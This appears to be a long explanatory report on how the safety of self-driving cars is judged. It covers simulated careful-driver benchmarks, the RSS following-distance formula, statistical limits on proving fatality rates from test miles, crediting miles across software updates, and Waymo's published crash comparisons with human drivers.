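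The main text of the regulation has a separate rule for cut-ins. It uses the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the speed at which it is closing, at the moment when the other car's front tyre is 0.3 metres past the lane marking. If the other car holds its speed and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds, the self-driving car must avoid a crash whenever

*time to collision > closing speed ÷ (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 seconds*

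In this example, the limit is 0.81 seconds, or a gap of 4.5 metres. The gap shrinks by 4 metres in the 0.72 seconds before that. If the sideways movement becomes visible when the model starts timing, the rule therefore covers gaps down to about 8.5 metres at that moment. This range includes some crashes that the simulated driver could not avoid.

The other model in Regulation 157 represents a driver who tries to prevent emergencies rather than only react well to them. This driver anticipates danger and brakes in proportion to it, at up to 4 metres per second squared in normal conditions and 6 in an emergency. At the same speeds, this driver would respond to a car moving across at any gap under about 42 metres, usually by braking gently. The regulation allows manufacturers to take guidance from either model.

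It is also unclear how closely the models match real drivers. Researchers took 38 near-crashes recorded in ordinary people's cars, all involving another vehicle cutting in, and replayed them with each model in place of the human. One model generally braked later than the humans had, and it crashed in three of the cases. The comparison favours the humans, because it includes only crashes that they avoided. Even so, a model of a careful and competent driver should not do worse than ordinary drivers in these situations.

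### Waymo's always attentive driver

In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (2022), Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo criticise the use of a fixed reaction time. People respond sooner when a danger develops quickly, and the moment from which to measure their reaction is often unclear. A car that runs a red light is obviously dangerous almost at once, but a car ahead that slows gently becomes a threat gradually.

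Waymo's alternative is a model called NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on the conflict"). It represents a sober driver who is always looking at the danger, which no real person manages. The simulated driver starts out expecting normal behaviour, such as the other car stopping at the light, and drops that expectation as evidence against it builds up. Waymo fitted the response times to recordings of human drivers in real traffic. Once the NIEON driver responds, braking reaches 8.3 metres per second squared in about 0.28 seconds, less than half the time the Regulation 157 driver takes to reach a slightly lower deceleration. The NIEON driver can also swerve.

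Scanlon and colleagues tested the model on fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. Outside engineers reconstructed 91 of the 107 crashes from police reports, photographs and other records, without knowing what the work was for. Waymo excluded large vehicles, roads with limits above 45 miles per hour and roads that had changed since the crash. It then replaced one of the original drivers with its own software in simulation. In an earlier analysis of these crashes, the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had made the first surprising move, such as running a red light. This is unsurprising, since replacing that driver with software rules out drunk driving and racing. The software also avoided 82% of the crashes in which it replaced the driver who had to respond.

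The comparison with NIEON used the 16 cases in which the Waymo software was responding to another road user and still had to brake or steer urgently.

| | Waymo software | NIEON driver |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes prevented, out of 16 | 12 | 10 |
| Reduction in the risk of serious injury | 93% | 84% |

The NIEON driver reduced the severity of five of the remaining six crashes. A difference of two prevented crashes out of 16 could easily be due to chance. The injury result is stronger, because the Waymo software left less than half as much risk as the NIEON driver did. But Waymo designed the benchmark and ran the simulations to assess its own product. Scanlon and colleagues' 2026 version of the paper for SAE International reports the same figures, so it adds no independent support.

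The NIEON driver also takes over from the Waymo software only once the emergency has begun, at whatever speed and position the software has chosen. If the software drove too fast past a row of parked vans, where a careful driver would have slowed down, the NIEON driver would start at the same speed, and the software might still do better in the comparison. NIEON therefore measures how competently a car responds to danger, but not how carefully it avoids danger.

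Waymo uses the comparison as a pass mark when it tests new software. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) explains that the company adjusts the test's strictness by changing the NIEON driver's response time. The test is stricter for conflicts with pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users than for conflicts with vehicles. This is a sensible priority, but setting the response time means that Waymo partly chooses its own benchmark.

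### A formula for keeping a safe distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is an attempt to define the "careful" part of the standard. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua developed it at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving technology. Their 2017 paper, *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, turns the legal duty to take reasonable care into five mathematical rules: do not hit someone from behind, do not cut in recklessly, do not take the right of way when others have not given it, be careful where visibility is limited, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

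For two cars travelling in the same direction, the rule against hitting someone from behind requires a minimum distance *d*:

*d = vt + ½at² + (v + at)² ÷ 2b − u² ÷ 2B*

Here *v* is the rear car's speed and *u* is the front car's. The rear car takes a time *t* to respond, and in the worst case it accelerates at *a* during that time. It then brakes at *b* or harder, while the front car brakes at no more than *B*. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

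Suppose both cars are travelling at 50 kilometres per hour, the rear car responds in half a second, and *a*, *b* and *B* are 2, 4 and 8 metres per second squared. The minimum RSS distance is then about 23 metres, while Regulation 157 requires at least 20.8 metres at this speed. If the rear car takes a full second to respond, the RSS distance increases to 34 metres.

When the gap falls below the minimum, the rear car must respond within the time *t* and brake until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that, if the assumptions hold, a car that does this never hits the car in front. In the proof, the car starts at a safe distance, and whenever the distance becomes unsafe, its response prevents a collision until the distance is safe again or the car has stopped. A developer can therefore check the rule by analysing the software, without waiting for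 crashes.

The guarantee fails if the car in front brakes harder than *B*, and the rear car cannot determine how good the other car's brakes are. A higher *B* makes failure rarer but following distances longer. If *B* were infinite, the car would treat every vehicle ahead as stationary, and the minimum distance in the example would be 35 metres. Other drivers would keep moving into a gap that long. The mathematics cannot determine which values amount to reasonable care. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set them, since they determine what drivers may assume about each other.

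The formula also takes the positions and speeds of both cars as given, so it offers no protection if fog hides the car in front. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat sensing errors in a separate part of their model. The formula doesn't give a crash rate either, because it doesn't include how often real drivers violate the assumptions. Other vehicles can still hit a car that follows all five rules. On a busy motorway, for example, a car with vehicles on every side has no action that guarantees its safety. RSS is meant to ensure that a self-driving car never causes a crash, which is a narrower goal than ensuring that nobody is hurt.

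### Crashes that only a machine could avoid

Suppose the car that cuts in at 40 kilometres per hour leaves a gap of 8 metres. The simple Regulation 157 driver cannot avoid a crash. But a self-driving car that starts braking after half a second, instead of 1.15 seconds, needs only 6.4 metres to avoid one. If its manufacturer then releases a software update that slows its response to a full second, the car will crash, but it will still meet the benchmark in this case because the simulated driver would have crashed too.

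In the annex that contains the driver models, UNECE expects automated systems to prevent some crashes that are unpreventable "by human standards". Its general requirements go further: the car must avoid a collision if it can do so safely and without causing another. The last rule of RSS is almost identical. Read literally, both rules base the standard on the car's own abilities, even though the simulated human determines which crashes count as preventable.

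If the standard depended entirely on what each machine can do, a company that fitted better sensors would take on stricter duties than a competitor with worse ones, and its car could fail in a situation where the competitor's passed. The human benchmark treats both companies alike. But it gives neither a reason to prevent crashes that a human driver could not avoid, and the people injured in those crashes are no better off because a human would also have hit them. The benchmark therefore works best as a minimum, combined with a duty such as reducing risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

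### Mistakes that no careful driver would make

Suppose a fleet causes two deaths a year over a distance in which careful human drivers would cause four. One of the two deaths happens because the software drives into deep floodwater that any careful driver would have seen and avoided. The fleet is safer overall, but driving into the floodwater was clearly incompetent.

A regulator could cite the same benchmark to approve the fleet or to reject it, depending on whether the standard applies to the overall result or to each action. The British Act refers to a "level of safety", and UNECE Regulation 157 defines unreasonable risk as an overall level of risk higher than that of a competently and carefully driven vehicle. The fleet meets both of these standards. The British draft principles, however, describe behaviour, and a car that drives into a flood fails them because it has not adapted to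 road conditions.

The law's treatment of human drivers suggests a middle course. A court does not normally ban a driver with a spotless record for life because of one careless mistake. Software differs because every car in the fleet has the same fault and will repeat the mistake in the next flood. That is a strong reason to make the company correct the fault quickly and keep its cars away from flooded areas until it does, but a weaker reason to withdraw the whole fleet. Replacing the fleet with careful human drivers would raise deaths from two a year to four, while correcting the fault would reduce them to one. The Department for Transport says the behavioural principles could inform decisions about penalties after release, which would allow this kind of response.

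The balance changes if the mistake suggests a wider problem. A car might drive into a flood because of a narrow gap in its training data, or because its software cannot judge the depth of anything transparent or reflective. In the second case, a fleet with only two deaths so far may have been lucky.

### Too low, or high enough

Several respondents to the British government's 2025 call for evidence thought the standard was too low. They argued that it is not a high standard even for humans, that machines should be capable of more, and that the public might not accept cars held to it. In research that the government cites, DG Cities found that a level of safety above that of the careful and competent driver could significantly increase public support.

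The surveys in China and South Korea also suggest that the public wants a stricter standard than the British one. If a careful driver's death rate is 30% below the average, as in the earlier example of the sober driver, a car that just met the British standard would be about 1.4 times as safe as the average driver. Respondents in both countries implicitly wanted roughly a fivefold improvement for fatal risks. The Act requires safety equivalent to "or higher than" that of careful and competent drivers, so it would allow a stricter standard, but ministers chose the lowest level it permits.

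Industry respondents replied that nobody has defined a higher standard, so nobody can measure one. They added that a higher standard would go beyond the international rules, and other respondents warned that it could delay self-driving cars and their benefits. One respondent suggested that very cautious cars might provoke human drivers to drive aggressively. The department largely accepted the arguments about measurement and delay. It pointed out that the behaviours people listed for a better driver were mostly the same as those they had listed for a careful and competent driver.

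The argument about measurement is weakened because it also applies to the chosen standard. The department says its call for evidence produced no clear definition of careful and competent driving either. But NIEON is a precisely defined driver who is more attentive than any human, and Waymo already tests against it. The department mentions an operator that uses an "ideal human driver", but suggests that such a driver might count as careful and competent under some definitions. If so, the standard may be much higher than the phrase suggests, and its level depends on which model an examiner chooses.

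Delay is a more serious objection, for the reasons that Kalra and Groves gave for early release, but the consultation includes no estimate of how many lives would be lost to it. A stricter standard for emergency responses alone would probably cause little delay for a company whose cars already outperform an always attentive driver in simulation. But it could keep a newer company's cars off the road for years, even if they were already safer than the drivers they would replace.

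## How many miles it takes to prove a failure rate

A self-driving car has to be driven a very long way before the absence of fatal crashes is good evidence that it is safe. Human drivers cover about 90 million miles for every fatal crash, so even a car twice as dangerous would usually complete its first 10 million miles without one.

### From a failure rate to a distance

Suppose that in every mile a car has the same small probability *r* of causing a death, whatever happened in the miles before. The probability of driving one mile without a death is 1 − *r*, and the probability of driving *n* miles without one is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. When *r* is tiny, this is almost exactly e⁻ʳⁿ, where e is about 2.718. Events that occur independently and at a constant rate form a Poisson process.

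Now suppose a regulator accepts the car only if it drives *n* miles without a death. A car whose true rate is exactly at the limit could still pass by luck, and the regulator wants to keep the chance of that small. If the regulator wants a confidence of *C*, that chance must be 1 − *C*, so e⁻ʳⁿ = 1 − *C*. Solving for the distance gives

*n = −ln(1 − C) ÷ r*

Because −ln(0.05) is about 3.0, 95% confidence requires the car to drive, without a death, the distance over which human drivers would cause three deaths. At 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, that is 250 million miles. For the European Commission's indicative figure of one death in ten million hours, the car must drive 30 million hours without a death, or 900 million miles at 30 miles per hour.

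This test often rejects good cars. A car twice as safe as human drivers would cause 1.5 deaths on average in 250 million miles, so it has only a 22% chance of passing. The regulator can instead allow a death or two and require a longer distance. In a Poisson process, the probability of exactly *k* deaths when *m* are expected is e⁻ᵐmᵏ ÷ k!. If the regulator allows one death, the probability of passing is the sum of the probabilities of zero deaths and one death, e⁻ᵐ(1 + m). This sum is 5% when *m* is 4.74, which takes 395 million miles at the human death rate.

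| Deaths allowed | Miles needed | Chance that a car twice as safe passes | Chance that a car five times as safe passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 250 million | 22% | 55% |
| 1 | 395 million | 31% | 75% |
| 2 | 525 million | 39% | 87% |
| 3 | 646 million | 46% | 93% |

The regulator has to choose a row before the test begins. If a company can extend a 250-million-mile test to 395 million miles after one death, a car exactly at the limit gets two chances to pass, and its chance of passing rises from 5% to 7.6%.

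### Why a small improvement is so hard to show

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates how many miles self-driving cars would have to drive to answer three questions with 95% confidence. The first is whether their failure rate is below the human rate, assuming no failures occur. The second is what their failure rate is, to within 20%. The third is whether their failure rate is below the human rate, assuming it is actually 20% lower. For the human rates, the paper uses American figures for 2013, which were 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles.

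| Question | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the rate below the human rate, with no failures? | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| What is the rate, to within 20%? | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Is a car that is 20% better than humans really better? | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. Kalra (2016) pointed out in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* that 10,000 cars would cover the 275 million miles in six weeks. But a company with 10,000 cars on public roads has already largely released its product.

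The answer to the last question, 11.3 billion miles, is about 40 times the answer to the first, 275 million, because the first assumes a car that never kills anyone. Over 11.3 billion miles, human drivers would cause about 124 deaths and a car that is 20% safer would cause about 99. The safer car's death count would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 10 (the square root of 99), so the gap of 25 is about 2.5 standard deviations. That is just enough for a test with a 5% chance of wrongly passing a car no safer than human drivers and an 80% chance of correctly passing one that is 20% safer. Over 275 million miles, human drivers would cause about 3 deaths and the safer car about 2.4, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

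In Kalra and Paddock's formula, the distance is

*n = q × (1.645 + 0.842)² ÷ (h − q)²*

where *h* is the human rate and *q* is the car's. The two numbers in the first bracket set the 5% and 80% levels. If the regulator accepts a 50% chance of recognising the better car, the second number becomes zero and the distance falls to 5 billion miles. Because the gap between the rates is squared, halving it roughly quadruples the distance. For a 5% improvement, Kalra and Paddock get 215 billion miles. For a 10% improvement, the threshold that Kalra and Groves considered for early release, the formula gives 51 billion. A company could therefore satisfy their policy and have no practical way of proving it from deaths.

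Large improvements are much easier to detect. A car five times as safe as human drivers has an 87% chance of passing the test that allows two deaths in 525 million miles. But passing shows only that the car is safer than human drivers. To show that it is at least five times as safe, the car would have to drive 1.25 billion miles without a death.

A regulator could also require only that the car be no more than slightly worse than human drivers, a test Kalra and Paddock mention. If "slightly" means 10% and the car is really 20% better, their formula gives 5 billion miles instead of 11 billion. But passing this test would not rule out an increase in deaths.

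All these distances were calculated as if the human rate were exact and fixed. Kalra and Paddock point out that it is an estimate, that people fail to report many injuries and crashes, and that the American death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. Allowing for these uncertainties would require even more miles. Injuries and crashes are common enough to measure with a large fleet, but they are an imperfect guide to deaths. A car that seldom crashes could still cause an unusual number of deaths if its few crashes happen at high speed.

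### An old limit on testing software

Engineers working on aircraft and nuclear reactors faced the same problem decades earlier. Civil aviation commonly required fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Its average time to failure is ten billion hours, so engineers testing one copy would expect to wait 1.14 million years to see it fail. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would expect to wait 114 years for the first failure.

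Engineers hoped to avoid the wait by fixing each fault as it appeared, plotting the falling failure rate and projecting the curve forward. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment, in which removing successive faults cut one program's chance of failure per input from 98% to less than 0.1%. On the fitted curve, the program would need 23 fixes to reach the required reliability, and finding the last fault alone would take about 340,000 years.

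*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains that software reliability improves more slowly over time because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first. Each later fault takes longer to find, and fixing it improves the software less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Self-driving cars have a similar problem with rare situations on the road, since each may add little to the overall failure rate but there are very many of them.

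Littlewood and Strigini also give a rule for someone with no other knowledge of a system. After it has run for a time *t* without failing, the probability that it will run for a further time *s* without failing is *t* ÷ (*t* + *s*). This probability is 50% when the two periods are equal, so to be 50% sure of a billion hours without failure, engineers would need to have already seen the system run for a billion hours without failing.

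This problem is less extreme for cars. The human death rate per hour is within the range that Butler and Finelli call moderate reliability, and the European indicative figure of 10⁻⁷ is exactly at the boundary between that range and "ultrareliability". Car fleets are also far larger than fleets of test aircraft. Testing can therefore establish a car's death rate eventually, but probably not before release, when the regulator most needs it.

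According to Littlewood and Strigini, aviation certification guidance set no numerical limit on software errors, because no available method could confirm one, and relied on good development practice instead. Britain's draft safety principles for self-driving cars omit a number for a similar reason. Littlewood and Strigini objected that good practice falls far short of the assurance needed. Nobody can confirm the conclusion of a risk analysis if it depends on a failure rate that can't be confirmed.

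### Confidence and probability

"95% confidence that the car meets the limit" means that a car over the limit would have at most a 5% chance of passing the test. The probability that a car that passed is within the limit may not be 95%, because it also depends on how many of the tested cars were over the limit.

Suppose 100 companies each drive a new design for 250 million miles, and a design passes if it has no deaths. Ten of the designs are ten times as safe as human drivers, and the other 90 are just over the limit. About seven of the good designs and four or five of the bad ones will pass. More than a third of the designs that pass are therefore over the limit, although each passed at 95% confidence. If 90 of the designs were good and ten were bad, fewer than 1% of those that passed would be over the limit.

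Bayesian statistics makes this starting information explicit. An assessor begins with a prior, which is the probability that the car meets the limit, based on everything known before the test. The assessor converts the prior to odds and multiplies them by how many times more likely the test results are if the car meets the limit than if it doesn't. Converted back to a probability, the new odds give the posterior, which is how likely the car is to meet the limit given the prior and the test results. This is what a regulator wants to know.

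The prior is hard to choose. With few or no deaths in the data, it can largely determine the conclusion, and a mathematically convenient prior may contain implausible assumptions. For example, under a uniform prior, every death rate from zero to one per mile is equally likely, which implies a 50% chance that the car kills someone in at least half of its miles.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only what the evidence supports, such as "I am 90% sure that the car is at least 100 times as safe as human drivers". Many priors fit that statement. The method finds the one that gives the lowest posterior probability, so the true answer can't be worse as long as the statement and the model of failures are sound.

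When no deaths occur, the most pessimistic prior puts the favourable 90% exactly at the company's goal and the other 10% only just above the limit. A car far above the limit would soon reveal itself by killing someone, whereas a car just above it is the hardest to detect. If *p* is the limit and *g* is the goal, the distance needed is

*n = ln(odds required ÷ odds before the test) ÷ (p − g)*

A 90% prior means odds of 9 to 1, and 95% means odds of 19 to 1, so the odds need to rise by a factor of only 2.1. The table uses the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and a goal of one hundredth of that rate. Zhao and colleagues report the figures for 90% and 10%, and the other two follow from the formula.

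| Prior probability that the car meets its goal | Miles without a death for a 95% posterior |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0 |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 10% | 476 million |

The strong prior requires about 200 million fewer miles than Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, and the weak prior requires about 200 million more. A company that begins 95% sure does not have to drive at all. These reductions are valid only if the prior is justified. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the prior could come from a simple backup system that stops the car without using machine learning, because engineers can verify it by conventional methods.

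A developer's track record is a weaker basis for confidence. By Littlewood and Strigini's reasoning, a developer that has succeeded in all *n* of its earlier projects, and has no other evidence, should expect the next to succeed with probability (*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2). It would need eight successes in a row to reach 90%. If success means a car 100 times as safe as human drivers, confirming a single success by testing would take about 27 billion miles without a death.

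The advantage of a strong prior also disappears after a single death. With the 90% prior, the method of Zhao and colleagues then requires about 1.6 billion miles instead of 69 million, while the classical requirement rises only from 275 million to 435 million. The increase is so large because the prior allows for the possibility that a car meeting its goal is almost perfect, with as little as one death in 10¹⁵ miles. A death would be extremely unlikely for such a car, so it is strong evidence for the alternative, a car just over the limit. An assessor who could justify a floor of one death in 10¹² miles would need about 920 million miles. Conservative Bayesian inference is therefore most useful for a car with strong design evidence and no deaths, and much less useful for a large, mature fleet that will have had some.

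### When the assumptions fail

The calculations so far assume that the rate stays constant and the miles are independent. A car's risk changes from one mile to the next, for example when it starts to rain, but the calculations still hold if the test contains the same mixture of conditions as later use. Suppose a car causes 0.8 deaths per 100 million miles in dry weather and 5 in rain. If 2% of its test miles are wet, its average is 0.88, which is below a limit of 1.2. If 10% of its later miles are wet, the same car averages 1.22 and exceeds the limit.

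Deaths are not independent when one cause leads to several of them. This already happens when two people die in the same crash, but the effect is small because American fatal crashes kill 1.08 people on average. Shared software could produce much larger clusters. If a flood or a faulty map update tended to cause five deaths across a fleet within hours, the fleet would have one fifth as many separate fatal events at the same death rate, and could easily drive 250 million miles between them. The fleet would have to drive 1.25 billion miles without a death to show the same rate with the same confidence.

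Miles driven repeatedly on the same streets are also statistically dependent, though less obviously. A car that has passed a junction safely 10,000 times will probably do so again, but the last thousand passes add little evidence about how it would handle a junction it has never seen.

The records may also lack enough detail. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied a monitor that decides whether to override the car's planned movement. Such a monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by not intervening when it should. They found that if a log records a failure but not which kind, even an assessor who tries to be cautious can reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion.

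When a car moves to a new territory, assessors must decide how much its old miles count as evidence. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, criticise the common practice of counting either all of the old evidence or none of it. In their example, a car moves from winter to summer driving in one city, and difficult situations fall from 14% to 9% of the total. The assessor is 90% sure that summer is no more dangerous. After 200 traffic situations in summer without a failure, the assessor can be at least 84.4% sure that the car fails less than once in 1,000 situations. Adding 1,000 failure-free situations from winter raises this to 89.9%, an increase that only about 120 more failure-free situations in summer would also give. Further winter driving adds less and less, because it can't remove the doubt about whether the seasons are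 comparable.

### Do miles on old software count?

Companies usually update their software during testing. The imagined service's 10,000 robotaxis drive 500 million miles a year. If it releases new software every month, each version drives about 42 million miles, a sixth of what it needs to show that it matches human drivers. If the count restarts with every update, no version will reach the required mileage.

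Adding up the miles from every software version can hide a dangerous update. Suppose 11 versions in a year each cause 0.6 deaths per 100 million miles and the twelfth causes 6. The average for the year is 1.05, below the human rate, because it mostly reflects versions the company no longer runs. The version now on the road is five times as dangerous as human drivers.

Resetting the count also discourages repairs. A company that discovered its cars drive into floodwater would lose its evidence by fixing the fault, so it might wait until the test was over to fix it. A sensible rule has to give old miles some credit, but deciding how much is difficult.

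Zhao and colleagues calculated this for a company that replaces version A with version B after A has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough to reach 95% under the strong prior. The distance B must drive depends on how sure the assessor is that B is no worse than A.

| Confidence that B is no worse than A | Further miles B must drive without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million |
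| 80% | about 170 million |

If the assessor is 99% confident that B is no worse than A, B still has to drive more than a quarter of the original test distance. At 80% confidence, B has to drive more than twice as far as A did, even though it starts with A's clean record. B can need the longer test because the assessor had a 90% prior that A met an extremely strict goal, but knows only that B is probably no worse than A. If engineers can repeat for B the design checks that justified the prior for A, they may do better to assess B from the beginning.

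Eventually, more driving by A increases the distance B must cover. A very long clean record suggests that A was exceptionally safe. In the most pessimistic case, the assessor's small doubt about B then becomes a belief that A was nearly perfect and B is dangerously worse. Few engineers would reason this way in practice, but the result shows that knowing only that B is "probably no worse" gives little protection, because it sets no limit on how much worse B could be.

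Littlewood and Strigini make the same point about repairs, since a bad repair can raise the failure rate by any amount. If an update has a 1% chance of making the car 100 times as dangerous and otherwise changes nothing, it roughly doubles the expected number of deaths. Limiting how much harm an update can do would be far more useful than showing that it probably does none. If engineers could show that an update at most doubles the death rate, 500 million miles without a death on the old version would be enough to show that the new one is no more dangerous than human drivers.

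Whether they can show this depends on the kind of update. A corrected speed limit on one street affects only the cars that use that street, so nearly all the old miles should still count. Retraining a neural network can change its response to almost any scene, including ones that the old version handled well. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) argues that data from earlier versions of such components probably can't support a claim about a new one, because engineers can't explain how the models work. Zhao and colleagues are somewhat more hopeful. They argue that if a simple backup system prevents most deaths and stays the same, the car's overall death rate may change little when the learned software does. They accept that this is only an approximation, because new software can make new kinds of mistakes that the backup wasn't designed to catch.

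Another approach is to track how the failure rate changes from one version of a car's software to the next. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) fitted reliability growth models to 51 months of Waymo's test data, counting each takeover by a human driver as a failure. Such models can help a company plan its testing, but in a later paper Zhao and colleagues argue against basing safety decisions on them. The average failure rate can fall even if the latest update made the car less safe. Takeovers are also far more common than deaths and may have different causes.

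Driving after the update can expose a serious mistake quickly. If an update makes the car ten times as deadly as human drivers, there is a 95% chance of a death within 25 million miles. Injuries are far more common than deaths, so an injury rate ten times the human rate would show up within about 390,000 miles, which 100 of the company's robotaxis could cover in four weeks. This early warning is a good reason to install new software on a small part of the fleet first. Small deteriorations are much harder to detect. Detecting a 20% increase in deaths takes billions of miles, as does detecting a 20% improvement.

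Salako and Muhammad describe a method by Bishop and colleagues for basing gradual release on repeated calculations. The company uses the fleet's record so far to calculate its chance of covering a limited further distance without a failure, drives that distance, and then calculates again. If a fleet has driven 100 million miles without a death and there is no other evidence, Littlewood and Strigini's rule gives it a 91% chance of completing the next 10 million without one, but only a 50% chance of completing the next 100 million. After a software update, the company would have to start from less than 100 million miles, and how much less depends on what its engineers can show about the change.

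## What fleets on the road have shown

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles (miles on public roads with no human driver in the car). American drivers have about three fatal crashes over that distance, so it is enough to measure injuries well but not deaths. Waymo publishes comparisons with human drivers for five areas: Phoenix (92 million miles), the San Francisco Bay Area (82 million), Los Angeles (67 million), Austin (21 million) and Atlanta (9 million).

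### How Waymo counts crashes

NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles since 2021. Waymo counts its crashes from these reports, regardless of who was at fault, and sorts them by outcome. An injury crash is one in which anybody was hurt, inside or outside the Waymo car. In an airbag crash, an airbag deployed in at least one vehicle, and in a serious-injury crash, the police recorded an incapacitating injury or a death. If Waymo has not yet obtained the police report, it marks the crash as "unknown", so the number of serious-injury crashes can rise later.

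Waymo's crash counts leave out crashes in which its car was legally parked or in which nothing touched its car. Police records of human drivers leave out such vehicles too, so the two sets of data are comparable in this respect, but some harm goes uncounted. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo car onto a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge, where it stopped in the right-hand lane. An SUV driver who steered around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) calls this one of the most dramatic crashes Waymo had recently reported, but Waymo's rules exclude it because neither vehicle touched the Waymo car. Human drivers also cause crashes without being hit, and police data do not show how often.

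### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

The human benchmark comes from police crash records and state mileage estimates for the counties where Waymo operates. It covers passenger vehicles and excludes freeways. To match its own figures, Waymo counts crashed vehicles in the benchmark instead of crashes, which makes the human rate much higher. In 2022, American drivers had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles.

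Waymo also adjusts the benchmark for where its cars drive within each county. Suppose human drivers crash four times per million miles downtown and once per million in the suburbs. If they do 90% of their driving in the suburbs, they average 1.3 crashes per million miles. For a robotaxi fleet that does half its driving downtown, the fair benchmark is 2.5, the rate human drivers would have if they split their miles the same way.

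Finally, Waymo corrects for crashes that people never report to the police. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, which means the true number is about 1.47 times the police figure. Waymo applies this correction to injury crashes in general but not to serious-injury or airbag crashes.

### Injuries and airbags

The first three rows of the table are calculated from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes. For example, Waymo reports 55 fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 94.8%, so the human figure is 58 and Waymo's is three.

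| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Injury crash involving a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Injury crash involving a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |

With only three serious-injury crashes, chance could have made the fleet look safer or more dangerous than it is. If crashes follow a Poisson process, a fleet that averages 8.8 over this distance has a 2.5% chance of having three or fewer, and a fleet that averages 0.62 has a 2.5% chance of having three or more. The 95% confidence interval is therefore 0.62 to 8.8 crashes, or 1% to 15% of the 58 expected from human drivers. The reduction is probably between 85% and 99%.

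This interval does not account for uncertainty in the number of crashes expected from human drivers, but that number would have to be more than six times too high for the interval to include no improvement over human drivers. San Francisco accounts for 33 of the 58 expected crashes because its benchmark crash rate per mile is nearly four times that of Phoenix. If San Francisco's benchmark rate were the same as Phoenix's, the expected total would fall to 34, and Waymo's three crashes would still be a 91% reduction.

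Crashes marked "unknown" could also change the result. In June 2026, an SUV hit a Waymo car from behind at high speed while the Waymo was waiting at a red light in Scottsdale, Arizona, and the SUV's driver went to hospital with serious injuries, according to The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*. If three such crashes were added to the count, the reduction would be 90%, with an interval of 77% to 96%.

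The reductions vary widely by type of crash. Human drivers would have had about 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, and Waymo had 15. For front-to-rear crashes, the figures are 169 and 88. Waymo can stop its cars from running red lights but has much less control over the drivers behind them. Understanding AI reviewed 78 Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind. Only one involved a moving Waymo car hitting another vehicle or a pedestrian in circumstances where Waymo might plausibly have been partly at fault.

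In that crash, in January 2026, the car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica during the morning drop-off. Waymo reported that the car had braked from 17 to 6 miles per hour, which the company thought a human driver could not have matched. The speed limit was 25, but a 15-mile-per-hour school zone began 40 feet away. The car may have responded better than a human would have but approached less carefully, and Waymo's NIEON comparison doesn't measure how carefully a car approaches.

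### Deaths

Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths, because it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant result. News and crash reports describe two fatal crashes involving its driverless cars in these areas before July 2026. In January 2025, according to SegmentFault, a speeding car hit an empty Waymo car stopped at a red light in San Francisco, and the six-car pile-up killed one person. In September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe, near Phoenix, ran into the back of a Waymo car that was slowing to turn. He fell into the road, and another car hit him and drove off, according to Waymo's report to NHTSA, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*.

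A third person died in August 2026 in Dallas, outside the five areas. An SUV hit a man who had walked into the road, and he then came into contact with a Waymo car in the opposite lane. Waymo told CBS News that its car had already detected him and slowed to about 5 miles per hour (*Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo*).

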